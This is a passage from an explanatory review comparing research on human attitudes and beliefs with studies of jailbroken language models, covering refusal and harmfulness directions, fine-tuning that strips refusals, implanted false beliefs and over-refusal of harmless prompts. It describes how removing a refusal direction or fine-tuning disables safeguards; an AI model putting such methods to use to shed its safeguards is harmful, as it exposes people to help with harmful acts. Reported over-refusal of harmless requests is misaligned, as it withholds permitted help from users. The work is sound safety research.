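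The smokers then took tests of their quick reactions. In one test, a picture appeared for a tenth of a second, followed by a Chinese character, which the smokers rated as more or less pleasant than average. People's reactions to the picture tend to affect their rating of the character. In the first study, smokers who had read the factual message called characters pleasant 10 percentage points less often after pictures of smoking than after other pictures. For those who had read the emotional message, the gap was 24 points.

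Smokers' quick reactions were more negative after the emotional message than after the other message in each of the four studies, although one of the two tests in the first study showed no clear difference. The statistically significant effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.79 standard deviations. But when Smith and De Houwer pooled their data, they found no reliable difference between the two messages' effects on what smokers said about their own preferences.

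It is less clear that the emotional message made anyone like smoking less than before. The third and fourth studies included a control group that read an unrelated text, and in both, this group's reactions fell between those of the other groups. In the third, the emotional message led to more negative reactions than the control text by 0.36 standard deviations, just short of significance, while the factual message led to significantly less negative ones. In the fourth, neither message differed significantly from the control text. Part of the gap between the messages may therefore come from smokers resisting the factual one. Smith and De Houwer suggest that smokers have heard such arguments so often that they have counterarguments ready.

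Tests of quick reactions are also an imperfect measure of evaluation. Sherman and Klein (2021) argue in *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* that these tests reflect several processes, including how well people suppress an unwanted response. Two people can get the same score on a test of attitudes to old age because one has a mild negative association and the other has a strong one but overrides it. A message might likewise change smokers' scores by changing how hard they try to control their answers.

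The larger gap is that the experiments compared attitudes but didn't track smokers' factual beliefs about smoking, so they don't show whether those beliefs stayed the same. A short emotional text probably didn't teach smokers much about the health risks, but it could have made those risks seem more likely or brought them to mind. Psychologists who think that people compute attitudes from beliefs would expect either change to make smokers' attitudes more negative. Researchers would have to measure beliefs too to settle the dispute described in *Beliefs Affect Intention and Behavior* over whether feelings have an influence of their own.

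### Keeping an attitude without the reasons

In the early twentieth century, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and shook hands with a patient who had amnesia. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* reports that the patient was later reluctant to shake his hand but had no specific memory of the pinprick.

Marcia Johnson, Jung Kim and Gail Risse tested something similar more carefully. *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* (1985) reports two experiments with patients who had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking. In one experiment, patients and people without the disorder listened to unfamiliar melodies. Five minutes later, both groups preferred those melodies to new ones by the same amount, but the patients were much worse at recognising which ones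 they had heard.

The other experiment paired photographs of two men with invented biographies. According to *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions*, one biography described noble acts such as saving someone's life, and the other described immoral acts such as abusing his wife. About 20 days later, the patients could recall almost nothing of the biographies. Yet 78% of them preferred the good man, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and they also rated the bad man less favourably.

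These patients kept an evaluation but lost access to the beliefs that had produced it. This is hard to explain if people must work out their attitudes each time from beliefs they can recall, but it fits the theory that people store evaluations separately, as when the diner remembers only that a restaurant is bad.

But the patients' ratings were less extreme than those of people without the disorder, so remembering the reasons probably contributes to an attitude. The patients may also have kept a vague belief, such as that one of the men was dangerous, which could support a preference even though they couldn't recall anything he did in the biography. And the patients had the relevant beliefs when they formed their attitudes, so the experiment doesn't show that people can acquire an evaluation without any supporting beliefs.

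This last point helps reconcile the amnesia evidence with the finding that conditioning depends on awareness. Researchers usually test awareness after the pairings, so they may be measuring memory instead. A person could notice a pairing, form an attitude because of it and then forget the pairing. Johnson's patients presumably understood the biographies as they heard them, so awareness at the time could still be necessary even if later memory isn't. *Evaluative Conditioning with Facial Stimuli in Dementia Patients* raises the same possibility. Its results suggest that conditioning still works in people with dementia, but these results are preliminary, partly because the healthy comparison group didn't show the expected effect.

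The same thing happens less dramatically in people with ordinary memories. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* cites a review by Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park, who found that people commonly form an impression of someone as information arrives and don't later remember the details behind it. A voter might update their opinion of a candidate throughout a debate and be quite sure of it a week later, but struggle to name anything the candidate said.

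### Correcting a belief without changing the attitude

Researchers have also run the opposite test, using fact-checks to change people's beliefs and measuring whether their attitudes change too. If people compute their attitudes from their beliefs, correcting a mistaken belief should sometimes change the attitude. In experiments that Briony Swire and colleagues published in 2017, Americans rated how much they believed statements by Donald Trump, then learned which were false. The corrections reduced belief in the false statements, even among Trump's supporters, but had little effect on whether they intended to vote for him. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues later corrected Trump's claims about crime and unemployment, and found that his supporters' beliefs became more accurate but their opinion of him stayed about the same.

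These studies have an advantage over most research on conditioning and emotional messages because they measured a belief and an attitude in the same people. They clearly show that a belief can change without a noticeable change in attitude, but they don't show that the attitude was independent of the person's beliefs.

Correcting someone's belief that crime is rising may not change their attitude to Trump, because the belief is about crime. To connect the two, they would need further beliefs, for instance that Trump misled them and that this makes him a worse candidate. A supporter might accept the correction but think that all politicians exaggerate. Even a belief about Trump himself may be only one of many that contribute to the attitude. If ten beliefs contribute equally and a correction halves the strength of one, the attitude changes by just 5%, which a survey could easily miss.

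*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) proposes that corrections reliably change beliefs but have negligible effects on attitudes because fact-checkers have usually targeted beliefs that matter little to the attitude. The paper tests this in two large online experiments. A language model asked people about political attitudes they held deeply and the beliefs they considered central to those attitudes, then wrote factual counterarguments. Some participants received an argument against their central belief, some against another relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, and the rest received a placebo.

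Arguments against central beliefs and arguments against peripheral ones both weakened the belief they targeted, and the effects were still there a week later. Arguments against central beliefs changed attitudes more, and the change lasted longer. So at least some firmly held attitudes depend on beliefs, but researchers who test only peripheral beliefs could miss this and conclude that an attitude is separate from beliefs in general.

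### Associations and propositions

In 2006 Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen proposed the associative–propositional evaluation model, which explains how a person's evaluation of something could diverge from their beliefs about it. The model distinguishes two kinds of mental structure, associations and propositions, which Stammers (2017) describes in detail in *A Patchier Picture Still*. An association is a link between two concepts that a person has often met together, and it doesn't specify how they are related. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word more quickly after seeing "bread" than after seeing "window". A proposition, such as "Dan loves George", specifies a relation, so people can reason from it. If Dan has bought a present for the only person he loves, it follows that he has bought one for George. A mere association between Dan and George wouldn't support this or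 any other inference.

According to the model, an evaluation starts with associations. For example, an office worker may have met a new colleague, Martin, only at tedious budget meetings. Seeing him in the corridor activates her memories of those meetings and produces a slight unpleasant feeling, which tests of quick reactions are supposed to detect. She can then turn the feeling into a proposition, "I dislike Martin", and compare it with other propositions she accepts. She may also think that Martin has done nothing wrong, and that it is unfair to dislike people who have done nothing wrong.

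These three propositions conflict, so she has to give one up. If she rejects "I dislike Martin", she will tell a researcher that she has nothing against him, but she will still associate him with tedium and may react badly to his face in a quick test. She could instead decide that a groundless dislike isn't unfair, and then she would report her dislike. Or she could decide that Martin has done something wrong after all, perhaps by talking too long at the meetings.

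In this model, an evaluation can therefore change while beliefs stay the same. More budget meetings could strengthen the association without changing anything she believes about Martin. The model also implies that this may not last, because people like their opinions to be consistent and may make sense of a new dislike by finding a reason for it. Researchers who measure beliefs immediately after changing an evaluation might find no difference, but they might find several if they wait a week.

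Eric Mandelbaum, a philosopher, and Jan De Houwer, a psychologist, argue that the quick evaluations in these experiments are propositional too. Associations are supposed to form gradually through repeated experience, and a single statement shouldn't change them. So if one sentence can change someone's quick evaluation of a thing, the evaluation probably isn't an association.

As Stammers reports, Aiden Gregg and colleagues ran an experiment with two invented tribes. Half the participants read one sentence stating which tribe was peaceful and civilised and which was savage and barbaric. The others went through 240 trials that paired one tribe with peace and civilisation and the other with savagery. On an Implicit Association Test, the first group showed preferences as strong as the second group's.

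Gregg and colleagues then tried to reverse the preferences. People who had read a sentence now read another that swapped the two descriptions, and their quick evaluations became less extreme. People who had gone through the pairings went through many more pairings with the tribes swapped, but their evaluations didn't change. This is the opposite of what we would expect if repeated pairings were the natural way to change a quick evaluation.

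Other experiments suggest that quick evaluations are also sensitive to meaning. Gawronski himself, with colleagues, led people to like or dislike certain strangers, then told them whom those strangers liked or disliked. Participants reacted well to people whom a disliked stranger disliked, apparently on the principle that an enemy's enemy is a friend. A purely associative account predicts that such people would seem doubly bad, because they are linked to two bad things. In a study by Pablo Briñol and colleagues, people read either a strong or a weak argument for hiring African American professors. Both texts mentioned such professors equally often, but people who read the strong argument showed less bias on the Implicit Association Test than those who read the weak one.

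These results count against a simple version of the associative theory, but there are still some ways to defend it. A sentence that calls a tribe savage pairs the two ideas, and a reader who imagines the tribe attacking a village may form an association in a few seconds. The experiment with the tribes also does not show that the 240 pairings worked by creating a belief, because two procedures can have equally strong effects for different reasons.

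The philosopher Neil Levy offers a different reply. He accepts that quick evaluations may have the structure of propositions but denies that they are beliefs, because they respond to only some of the relevant evidence. A person who learns that a dog is old, toothless and friendly should draw the same conclusion from each fact, but their fear might fade in response to one and not the others. Levy calls such states "patchy endorsements". Stammers objects that many ordinary beliefs are just as patchy, and that some quick evaluations respond to evidence better than some beliefs do. On this view, quick evaluations and beliefs lie on a continuum with no clear boundary.

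Mandelbaum and De Houwer's argument weakens one line of evidence that people's evaluations can change while their beliefs stay the same. In the experiment with the invented tribes, people who read that a tribe was savage acquired a belief and an evaluation together, so the result is not an example of one changing without the other. If conditioning generally works this way, then every changed evaluation comes with a changed belief, even if the belief is only that a Pokémon appeared alongside pleasant things.

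But the argument is about the form in which the mind stores an evaluation, while the distinction between attitudes and beliefs is mainly about content. Even if "lock-picking is bad" and "lock-picking takes practice" are both propositions, stored in the same way and open to the same kind of reasoning, a person could still revise one and keep the other. So Mandelbaum and De Houwer could be right about the structure of attitudes, and an evaluation could still change while descriptive beliefs stay the same. But if they are right, that change isn't evidence for two separate systems in the mind.

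### How far the evidence goes

The strongest evidence that attitudes or beliefs can change without the other comes from fact-check studies, where beliefs change and attitudes do not. The amnesia experiments show that people can keep an evaluation after they can no longer recall what it was based on. Neither result quite matches the pattern that researchers attribute to jailbroken language models, in which the evaluation changes and the knowledge does not. The main evidence for that pattern in people comes from studies of conditioning and emotional messages, where researchers have often measured attitudes well but beliefs barely or not at all.

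Measuring a few beliefs wouldn't be enough to show that beliefs stayed the same. If a person has twenty beliefs about smoking and their attitude changes because one of those beliefs did, a questionnaire that covers five at random will miss the change three times out of four. A questionnaire about peripheral beliefs would miss it more often. Averages can also hide changes when a belief grows stronger in some participants and weaker in others.

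When researchers change how much people like something and then measure several beliefs, as Yang and colleagues did with invented groups, some stated beliefs change and others don't. That supports a limited separation between liking and belief, though probably not between liking and the belief that something is harmful.

A single experiment showing a double dissociation between attitudes and beliefs would be more convincing than the evidence from separate experiments. Researchers could first ask people which beliefs their attitude to smoking depends on, as *When Information Affects Attitudes* did for political issues. They could then give some participants an experience meant to change only their feelings, and give others a correction to a peripheral fact. They would measure all the beliefs and the attitude again, both immediately and a week later. The separation would be well supported if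 the feelings group changed its attitude but kept its beliefs, including the central ones, while the correction group changed its belief about the peripheral fact but kept its attitude.

Such an experiment is hard to run on people, who tire of long questionnaires and remember their earlier answers. It is easier with a language model, because researchers can ask it thousands of factual questions before and after a change in its training, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers don't affect later ones.

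## Whether a model's factual knowledge survives changes to refusal

The claim that a jailbreak changes a model's attitude but not its knowledge combines two claims, and the one about knowledge is easier to test. A jailbroken model that defines lock-picking correctly has clearly kept some knowledge, but one correct definition is weak evidence that it kept the rest. A model could lose much of what it had learned about locks and still repeat a sentence that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

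Researchers have looked for better evidence by studying where models store facts, how training changes their weights and how many questions they answer correctly. Much of this research is about training that adds refusal or suppresses some other behaviour, so it provides only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

### Finding where a model stores a fact

Researchers use causal tracing to find which hidden states carry a fact. They copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another and check whether the answer changes. Du and colleagues used this method to compare models before and after post-training.

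In the first run, the model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers record the hidden state of every token at every layer. The prompt starts with four other statements and their correct labels, so the model continues with "TRUE" or "FALSE". In the second run, the model reads a false statement that differs only in its subject, "The city of Seattle is in France", and the researchers record its hidden states too.

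In the third run, the model reads the Seattle statement again, but the researchers replace one hidden state with its counterpart from the Paris run. For instance, they might replace the state for "Seattle" at layer 10 with the state for "Paris" at layer 10. The model then finishes its computation, and the researchers calculate

*M* = log [*P*(TRUE) / *P*(FALSE)]

Suppose that without replacement the model gives "TRUE" a probability of 10% and "FALSE" 90%, so *M* is about −2.2. If the replacement changes these to 80% and 20%, *M* rises to about 1.4 and the answer flips, so that hidden state must carry information the model uses to answer. If *M* stays near −2.2, the state makes little difference on its own. Repeating the third run for every token and layer, and averaging over many pairs of statements, maps where the model stores this kind of fact.

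For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the important places were the subject ("Paris"), the object ("France") and the last token of the prompt. Maps of these places in the base model and the finished chat model had correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 on seven sets of statements, which covered cities, comparisons of numbers, Spanish vocabulary and facts from the post-training data.

The method probably explains some of this agreement. Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, which removes small differences between the models. They also scaled each map to its own range, so a model in which every replacement had half the effect would produce the same map. The maps therefore show that facts are stored in the same places after post-training, but not that as many are stored or that they are stored as firmly.

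### What post-training keeps and what it changes

Moving hidden states between models tests more directly whether the knowledge itself survives. When Du and colleagues copied states from the base model into the post-trained one, the answer almost always changed as expected. Copying in the other direction often failed. Knowledge can evidently survive post-training, since the post-trained model could still use the old representations of facts, but it had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

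The truthfulness direction also carried over from the base model to the chat model. A probe trained on the base model's hidden states distinguished true statements from false ones in the chat model, with accuracy within four percentage points of a probe trained on the chat model itself. Steering the chat model with the base model's truthfulness direction worked about as well as steering it with its own.

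The refusal direction transferred poorly from the base model to the chat model. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction to its hidden states made it refuse all of 100 harmless requests, whereas adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. The base model's direction produced 85 refusals in an intermediate model that had gone through only part of post-training. Still, post-training changed the representation of refusal much more than that of truth, which is good evidence that the two are separable.

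This evidence about jailbreaks is only indirect, because it compares models before and after developers train them to refuse. A jailbreak starts from a model that already refuses. Further fine-tuning to remove the refusals starts from different weights and uses different examples than the original refusal training did, so it may not reverse the earlier changes, or it may change something else as well.

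These tests also used only harmless facts, such as facts about cities and numbers. A jailbreak might leave those unchanged but alter what the model represents about the topics it used to refuse. In people, beliefs about whether something is harmful seem especially likely to change along with an attitude, and the same could be true of a model.

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) gave a base model and its post-trained versions 100 questions about medical codes, such as "What is the description of the medical code 87.15 in ICD9PROC?", and 100 statements containing the answers. They then measured the cosine similarity between the models' hidden states, where 1 means that two states point in exactly the same direction. The average similarity between the base model and the standard chat version was 0.966 for questions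 and 0.976 for statements.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly changes how a model processes questions and leaves its representations of facts intact. The two figures for this chat model differ by only 0.01, though their order was the same in the other post-trained versions the researchers tested. Both mostly reflect how close the chat model's hidden states stayed to the base model's.

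### Suppressing a behaviour without deleting what supports it

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), is a major source of the idea that safety training hides abilities instead of removing them. They used direct preference optimisation to train GPT-2 medium, a small older model, to write less toxic text. This method shows a model pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Training reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.21.

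Before the training, Lee and colleagues had identified neurons that made insults and swear words more likely. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. The training left these lists almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, but the neurons became less active. They concluded that the model had learned to bypass its capacity for toxic text, and they restored the toxic output.

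Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that this explanation was incomplete. They copied the toxic neurons' post-training activity into the original model, which should have reproduced most of the improvement if lower activity in these neurons were the main cause. In four models, including the one Lee and colleagues had used, it reproduced between 2.5% and 24%. The rest came from small shifts in activity across all the neurons. Just over half of them now promoted toxicity less and the others promoted it more, with a net reduction.

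Yang and colleagues also found that the neurons' lists barely changed, which supports that part of the earlier result. But tiny changes in weights were enough to halve a model's toxicity score, so they might be enough to change its factual answers too. Near-identical weights before and after a jailbreak therefore would not show that the model's knowledge was intact. Toxicity is also a way of writing rather than a fact, and a model might keep one more easily than the other.

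How long a model keeps a suppressed ability may depend on how long training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose grammar they fully controlled. In one version, each symbol had six interchangeable expressions, much like synonyms. They trained small models on the full language, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only three of the six.

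The three missing expressions soon fell from half of the models' output to almost nothing. But when Luo and colleagues gave a model a sentence containing a missing expression, the model's hidden state was nearly the same as for a permitted synonym, and the model could still use the expression to predict what came next. This understanding broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. If every adjustment pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps. If the adjustments are random, many cancel out and the weight moves about η√*t*. Moving a distance *d* therefore takes about *d*/η steps in the first case and *d*²/η² in the second. Tripling the learning rate should make a steady change happen in a third as many steps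 and a random one in a ninth as many.

Luo and colleagues found that the behaviour was lost in the first pattern and the representation in the second. The fine-tuning examples seem to push the model steadily away from using the missing expressions, while its understanding of them degrades through accumulated random drift.

They found something similar in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French long before the hundredth step. Until about that step, its hidden states still distinguished real French sentences from scrambled ones, and further training could restore its French immediately. After that, it relearned French much less well. Two larger models that write code showed the same pattern only in some cases.

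If jailbreaks by fine-tuning work the same way, a short run could remove refusals long before it damaged what the model knows about locks, while a much longer run might also make the model lose facts that nobody meant to change. Whether knowledge survives may therefore depend on how long the model is trained, even when the training examples are the same. A prompt can't cause this loss because it doesn't change any weights.

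### Accuracy after a model loses its safeguards

Some measurements of models without working safeguards combine knowledge and willingness to answer in a single score. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) multiplied a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by how often it complied with harmful requests. The score rose substantially once models lost their safeguards, and it rose more in larger models. But the increase doesn't show whether the models kept their knowledge. If accuracy fell from 70% to 50% while compliance rose from 10% to 90%, the score would still rise from 0.07 to 0.45.

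In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on its own. When jailbroken, the least capable Claude model they tested lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, and the most capable lost an average of 7.7%. Accuracy fell less on questions that relied mostly on recall than on those that needed a lot of reasoning.

The losses that Zhu and colleagues found came from prompts, which don't change a model's weights. The models must therefore still have stored the same facts, but they were worse at using them. The difference between recall and reasoning fits this, since a model handling a complicated prompt has more chances to go wrong in a long chain of reasoning than in retrieving one fact. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but didn't test it.

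Fine-tuning can make a model forget facts it knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tune a model on a mixture of facts it knows well and facts it doesn't know, then test it on other well-known facts they held back from training. Training on the unknown facts makes the model get more of the held-back ones wrong, even though nothing in the training contradicted them. So fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals may also damage its other knowledge if the training examples contain information new to the model.

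But a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has lost a fact. Zhang and colleagues gave the chat model DeepSeek-V3 multiple-choice questions about medical codes. It got 54% right when it answered directly and 72% right when they told it to first recall where each code belonged in the classification. Some of the improvement may have come from ruling out wrong options, but the instruction supplied no medical facts, so the model must have had relevant knowledge that it hadn't used.

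Training can improve this kind of access too. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on obscure facts, then tested it on common facts of other kinds that it had always got wrong. It answered 10.1% of them correctly, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same obscure facts. The training data didn't include the common facts, so the model had probably learned them in pre-training but hadn't been able to retrieve them.

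Overall scores are hard to interpret when a jailbreak changes how well a model can retrieve facts. A jailbroken model that scores lower might have lost some facts or just become worse at retrieving them. A model that scores the same might have lost five facts and gained access to five others. Comparing the answers to each question before and after the jailbreak, with each question asked in several ways, would reveal much more than comparing average scores.

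### What "intact" should mean

Even correct answers to every question might not show that a model's knowledge has survived, since the model could recite facts without relying on them for anything else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) presents tests for this problem, though it applies them to new facts rather than ones the models already knew. The researchers gave models false information, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and tested how closely each false claim came to resemble ordinary knowledge. They call this belief depth and divide it into generality, robustness and internal representation.

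A fact is general if the model uses it when answering questions about something else. Slocum and colleagues tested this by asking models to write the software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. A fact is robust if the model sticks to it under pressure. To test this, they told models that their training had included something false, asked them to criticise a text that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. They also used probes to check whether the model's hidden states for the false fact looked like those for true statements.

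Researchers tried three ways of implanting each of 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama: a persuasive prompt, a targeted edit of a few weights, and fine-tuning on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated the fact as true.

| How the model received the false fact | Uses it in other tasks | Keeps it under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually | Often gives it up |
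| Targeted edit | Rarely | Often gives it up |
| Fine-tuning on invented documents | Usually | Usually, unless the fact is very implausible |

The prompted models show why one test isn't enough. They used the false facts in other tasks, and a standard truth probe classified most of these facts as true, but the models often dropped them when challenged. One fine-tuned model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

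The same tests could show whether a jailbroken model's knowledge of locks is intact. Besides defining lock-picking, the model should be able to explain why a worn key sometimes fails or estimate how many spare pins a locksmith uses in a year. It should keep saying that the pins hold the cylinder still when someone insists that they are decorative. Its hidden states should also still represent true statements about locks as they represent other true statements. A model that passed all these tests would have kept its knowledge in a much stronger sense than one that could only repeat the definition.

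A jailbreak may make a model more agreeable, which complicates the robustness test. If the model then accepts that the pins are decorative, it may have lost confidence in the fact or may just be going along with the user. A researcher could distinguish these by asking the same question in a new conversation, where nobody has expressed a view. If the model answers correctly there, it probably retains the fact but has become more likely to defer to users.

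### What a knowledge probe can miss

The internal tests are hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe, trained to separate true statements from false ones, with implanted facts in both groups. It identified most of the false facts that the standard probe had classified as true, and missed only some of the most plausible ones, such as invented news events. This might suggest that the model had known all along which facts were false.

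Slocum and colleagues warn against that conclusion. They found that one of these probes relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected a trace of how the model learned the fact. In a jailbroken model, a probe might similarly detect a side effect of the jailbreak unrelated to what the model takes to be true.

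Probes for truth also depend heavily on wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negation or translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so poor results couldn't be due to the probes having seen only unaltered ones. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, probes separated true from false almost perfectly for simple, unaltered statements. The separation became steadily worse as the text became less like the model's likely pre-training data, even for questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test.

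Haller and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' knowledge is itself shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. The model may instead still have the fact but represent it in a form the probe can't detect or at a point in the text the probe doesn't cover. Either way, a strangely worded jailbreak prompt could make a truth probe perform worse just because the wording is strange. A fair comparison would need equally strange prompts that don't stop the model from refusing.

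Some probes for knowledge can succeed by detecting a text's topic, without measuring truth. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell definitions of lock-picking from definitions of tax fraud, and it works as well after a jailbreak as before. This result doesn't show that the model still understands both concepts, because the probe could be detecting only whether the text is about locks or money. Even if the jailbreak had given the model false beliefs about how locks are picked, its hidden states would still indicate that the text was about locks, and the probe would work just as well.

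A better probe would have to separate correct statements about lock-picking from incorrect ones that use almost the same words, such as "The right key lines up the pins" and "The wrong key lines up the pins". The researcher would also have to decide whether to reuse that probe after the jailbreak or train a new one. The old probe may fail just because the information has moved to a different direction, and a new probe may succeed by finding information that the model no longer uses. Causal tracing with the same pairs of statements could help resolve this ambiguity by showing whether the model's answers still depend on the hidden states that carry the fact.

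## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

If a jailbreak leaves a model's knowledge of locks unchanged, something else must explain why the model now helps a user break into a neighbour's flat. The model might have stopped classifying the request as harmful, or it might still classify it as harmful and help anyway. The user could receive the same answer in both cases, so researchers have looked for the difference in models' hidden states.

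Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction in a chat model's hidden states largely controls whether it refuses. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. They found it by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. But a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so the two groups differ both in harmfulness and in how the model responds. The direction could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal, or a mixture of the two.

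### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by using cases where models mistakenly accepted harmful instructions or refused harmless ones. They sorted instructions into four groups by whether each was harmful and whether the model refused it. None of the instructions were jailbreaks.

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark where it ends, and the model starts its reply after these markers. Zhao and colleagues then compared hidden states at the last token of the instruction and at the last marker. The model has read the entire instruction by either position, so any difference between them comes from further processing, not from new information about the request.

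At each position, they found the centre of the refused harmful group and the centre of the accepted harmless group, and checked which was closer to the mistakes. One of their measures subtracts two cosine similarities:

*s* = cos(*h*, *c*₁) − cos(*h*, *c*₂)

Here *h* is the hidden state for an instruction, *c*₁ is the centre of the refused harmful group and *c*₂ is the centre of the accepted harmless group. Suppose a model wrongly refuses to help someone open their own jammed shed. At the end of the instruction, the similarities of *h* to *c*₁ and *c*₂ might be 0.5 and 0.7, so *s* is −0.2 and the request falls among the harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they might be 0.8 and 0.6, so *s* is +0.2 and the request falls among the refused ones.

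Zhao and colleagues found this pattern for both kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | End of the instruction | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction that the model accepted | Closer to refused harmful instructions | Closer to accepted harmless instructions |
| Harmless instruction that the model refused | Closer to accepted harmless instructions | Closer to refused harmful instructions |

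Hidden states therefore grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's response at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring positions, but the last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

This doesn't yet show that the model represents refusal separately from harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues point out that the hidden states at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness, which the model has misjudged. In that case, the model refused to help with the shed because it had come to judge the request harmful, and a single signal would have changed value between the two positions.

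### The reply inversion test

To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues used steering. They took the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the end of the instruction as a harmfulness direction, and extracted a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of only about 0.1. Yet adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions. Refusals alone can't show what the directions represent, because a model might refuse to give a cake recipe either because it misjudges the request as harmful or because steering triggers a refusal directly.

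Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to opposite answers. They told the model what a user wanted to do and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Models often say "Certainly" when they agree to help, and "No" resembles a refusal. A direction that makes the model judge the request more harmful should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that only makes the model produce words of refusal should push it towards "No".

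The slides with which Zhao and colleagues presented the work give two examples:

| What the user wants to make | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Steering along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| A bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model answer that making a cake could cause harm, and also made it refuse ordinary requests for cake recipes. A change in the harm judgement explains both results. If the direction simply promoted agreeable words like "Certainly", it would not cause the refusals.

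The cake example is less informative about the refusal direction because the answer was "No" both before and after steering, as it would be if the direction had no effect. The bomb example is the better test. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely, but the answer changed to "No".

This "No" may not count as a refusal. One reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that a model that was refusing would decline to answer the question, whereas this one answered it. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal" mainly describes what the direction does, which is to make the model produce words that mean refusal in the given context. If the model were free to answer in its own words, they expected some replies to decline and others to amount to "No". The refusal direction may therefore represent something shallower than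 a decision not to help, and further from an attitude.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more across categories of risk than refusal directions did. A model might therefore make several related harm judgements, perhaps one for violence and another for fraud, that feed into one general refusal mechanism. Changing that mechanism would affect requests of every kind, so the change would look less like a new attitude to a particular thing.

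### Whether the separation holds up

Other researchers have found the same separation, though less cleanly. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of a Qwen model's answers about harm and 23% of a Llama model's, but the Llama result disappeared in a stricter test against random directions of the same strength. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes the two representations as "partially distinct" in longer conversations.

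A low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weak evidence on its own, because the cosine can change from layer to layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured it at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 of 32, then separated in the late layers. A researcher who looked only at the middle of this model might conclude that harmfulness and refusal were the same thing.

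The choice of examples can also mislead. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) initially found a cosine of about 0.1 between harmful content and refusal, and concluded that refusal depended on a separate feature. It then varied harmfulness and alarming vocabulary independently, and withdrew that conclusion because models refused every harmful prompt, even those with no alarming words. The low cosine had come largely from harmless prompts that models refused because they sounded dangerous.

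That result shows that refusal normally follows the harm judgement, which is what developers want, but not that the two are identical. The models refused 59% of the harmless prompts that contained alarming words, although a probe for harm gave these prompts an average score of only 0.23. If the probe was right, the models often refused requests they had classified as harmless, as Zhao and colleagues also found. The reply inversion test is stronger evidence than any cosine similarity because it shows the two directions having opposite effects.

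### Which signal a jailbreak changes

Because the signals are separate, a jailbreak could act on either. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts reduced the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely in place. They also built a detector that classified prompts using only the model's own harm signal. On one class of jailbreak prompts, the detector for Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. So the jailbroken model's hidden states often contained the information that the request was harmful, even as the model complied.

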